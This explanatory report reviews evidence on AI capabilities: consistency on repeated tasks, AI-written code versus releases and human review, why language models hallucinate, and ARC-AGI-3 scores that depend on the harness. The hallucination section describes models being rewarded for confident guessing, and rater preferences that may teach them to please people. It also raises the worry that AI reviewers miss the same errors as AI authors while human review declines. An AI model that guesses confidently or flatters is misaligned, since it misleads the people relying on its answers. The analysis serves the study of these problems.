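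A model with a 50% success rate might complete the same half of the tasks every time, or it might have an even chance of completing any task. The first is easier to manage, because people can learn which tasks to keep for themselves. Tang and colleagues ran each task three times to distinguish the two. Astra had the best success rate, 44%, and completed 36% of the tasks in all three attempts. If its chance had been 44% on every task, it would have completed only about 9% of them all three times. Its successes were therefore mostly on the same tasks each time.

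### More code, but not many more releases

Horizons come from test tasks that a program can usually score. In a company, someone has to review the code, combine it with the rest of the product and decide whether to release it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Developers submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before merging it into the product.

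At the level of AI use the company had reached in April 2026, there were 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer as before. There were 1.4 times as many reverts, which undo an earlier change, so reverts per pull request fell by about 22%. The share of pull requests that the company merged hardly changed.

These figures are compatible with stable quality, but they are weak evidence for it. The revert rate counts only errors that someone noticed and undid, not those that a later change fixed or that nobody has found. The share of pull requests with at least one human review also fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the AI reviewer missed the same mistakes as the AI author, both the merge rate and the revert rate could look good while errors built up. Counting the faults that customers report, per change and over a longer period,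 would be a better test.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not, and compared how their work changed. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. Releases rose by only about 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately but total use did not grow.

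Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that humans still have to do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. In a standard production formula with this elasticity and, for illustration, equal weights for both, multiplying AI work by 2.8 without increasing human effort raises output by 24%. Unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%.

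The study covers far more developers than one company's records, but it measures errors even less directly. Commits measure activity, so a developer who needs three commits to repair a faulty one looks more productive. Mistakes in AI-written code could be one reason releases lag behind, since people have to find and fix them, but slow approval of good code would produce the same gap.

### Why models guess

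Faulty code often fails a test, but a false statement in a report may look exactly like a true one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and testing encourage models to state falsehoods confidently. A model that can't distinguish a false statement from a true one will sometimes generate the false one. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

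Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One guesses the other 400 and gets a quarter of them right, while the other abstains. If wrong answers aren't penalized, the guesser scores 700 and the abstainer 600, even though the guesser gave 300 false answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser drops to 400 and the abstainer stays at 600. In general, if a wrong answer loses w points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above w / (1 + w), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

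A useful test therefore reports right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Accuracy alone doesn't show the 300 false answers, and counting only false answers would favour a model that never answers. Kalai and colleagues want the leading tests to change their scoring, because an extra test of false answers would do little while the main rankings still reward guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), even WildBench, which gives partial credit for uncertainty, can score "I don't know" below a fair answer with small made-up details.

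The argument about grading is convincing but probably incomplete. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises evidence that people who rate answers during training prefer answers that agree with them, which could also teach a model to please instead of admitting doubt. The paper also describes a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. In that proof, "I don't know" also counts as a mismatch, so the proof does not rule out a model that abstains instead of inventing an answer.

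Abstention works only if the model has some signal of when it is likely to be wrong. Larger models seem to have one, since the same summary cites work in which they were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. That is encouraging for familiar kinds of question, but the calibration may not hold for unfamiliar ones, because image networks lost much of theirs on unfamiliar pictures.

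### Learning the rules of a new game

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well models cope with unfamiliar tasks. It consists of interactive puzzles with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a solution (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a comparable setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

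A second figure, 99.9%, came from a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The other harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra scored 96.7% with that harness even when its reasoning setting was turned off, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. OpenAI had already found in July that two similar settings tripled an earlier model's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

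Some failures under the standard harness therefore happened because information was lost, not because the model couldn't work out the rules. That makes 99.9% a fair measure of what the model and OpenAI's software can do together. But it can't be compared with the 0.5% from March, since earlier models might also have done better with similar software.

The rise to 62.7% is strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat solutions from their training data. Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, and it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The individual games were new, but developers had known the format for six months and could have trained their models on similar puzzles. The score does not show whether they did.

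The puzzles are also easier than many new situations at work. They have definite rules that a player can discover by trying things, whereas an employee may get no clear feedback for months and may not be free to experiment. The puzzles also wait for each move. The games that Aggarwal and Welleck built were unfamiliar too, and Astra completed 9% of them at normal speed. These games differ from the puzzles in more than timing, but Astra completed 75% of them with the clock paused, which suggests that it could work out most of them, but not fast enough at normal speed.
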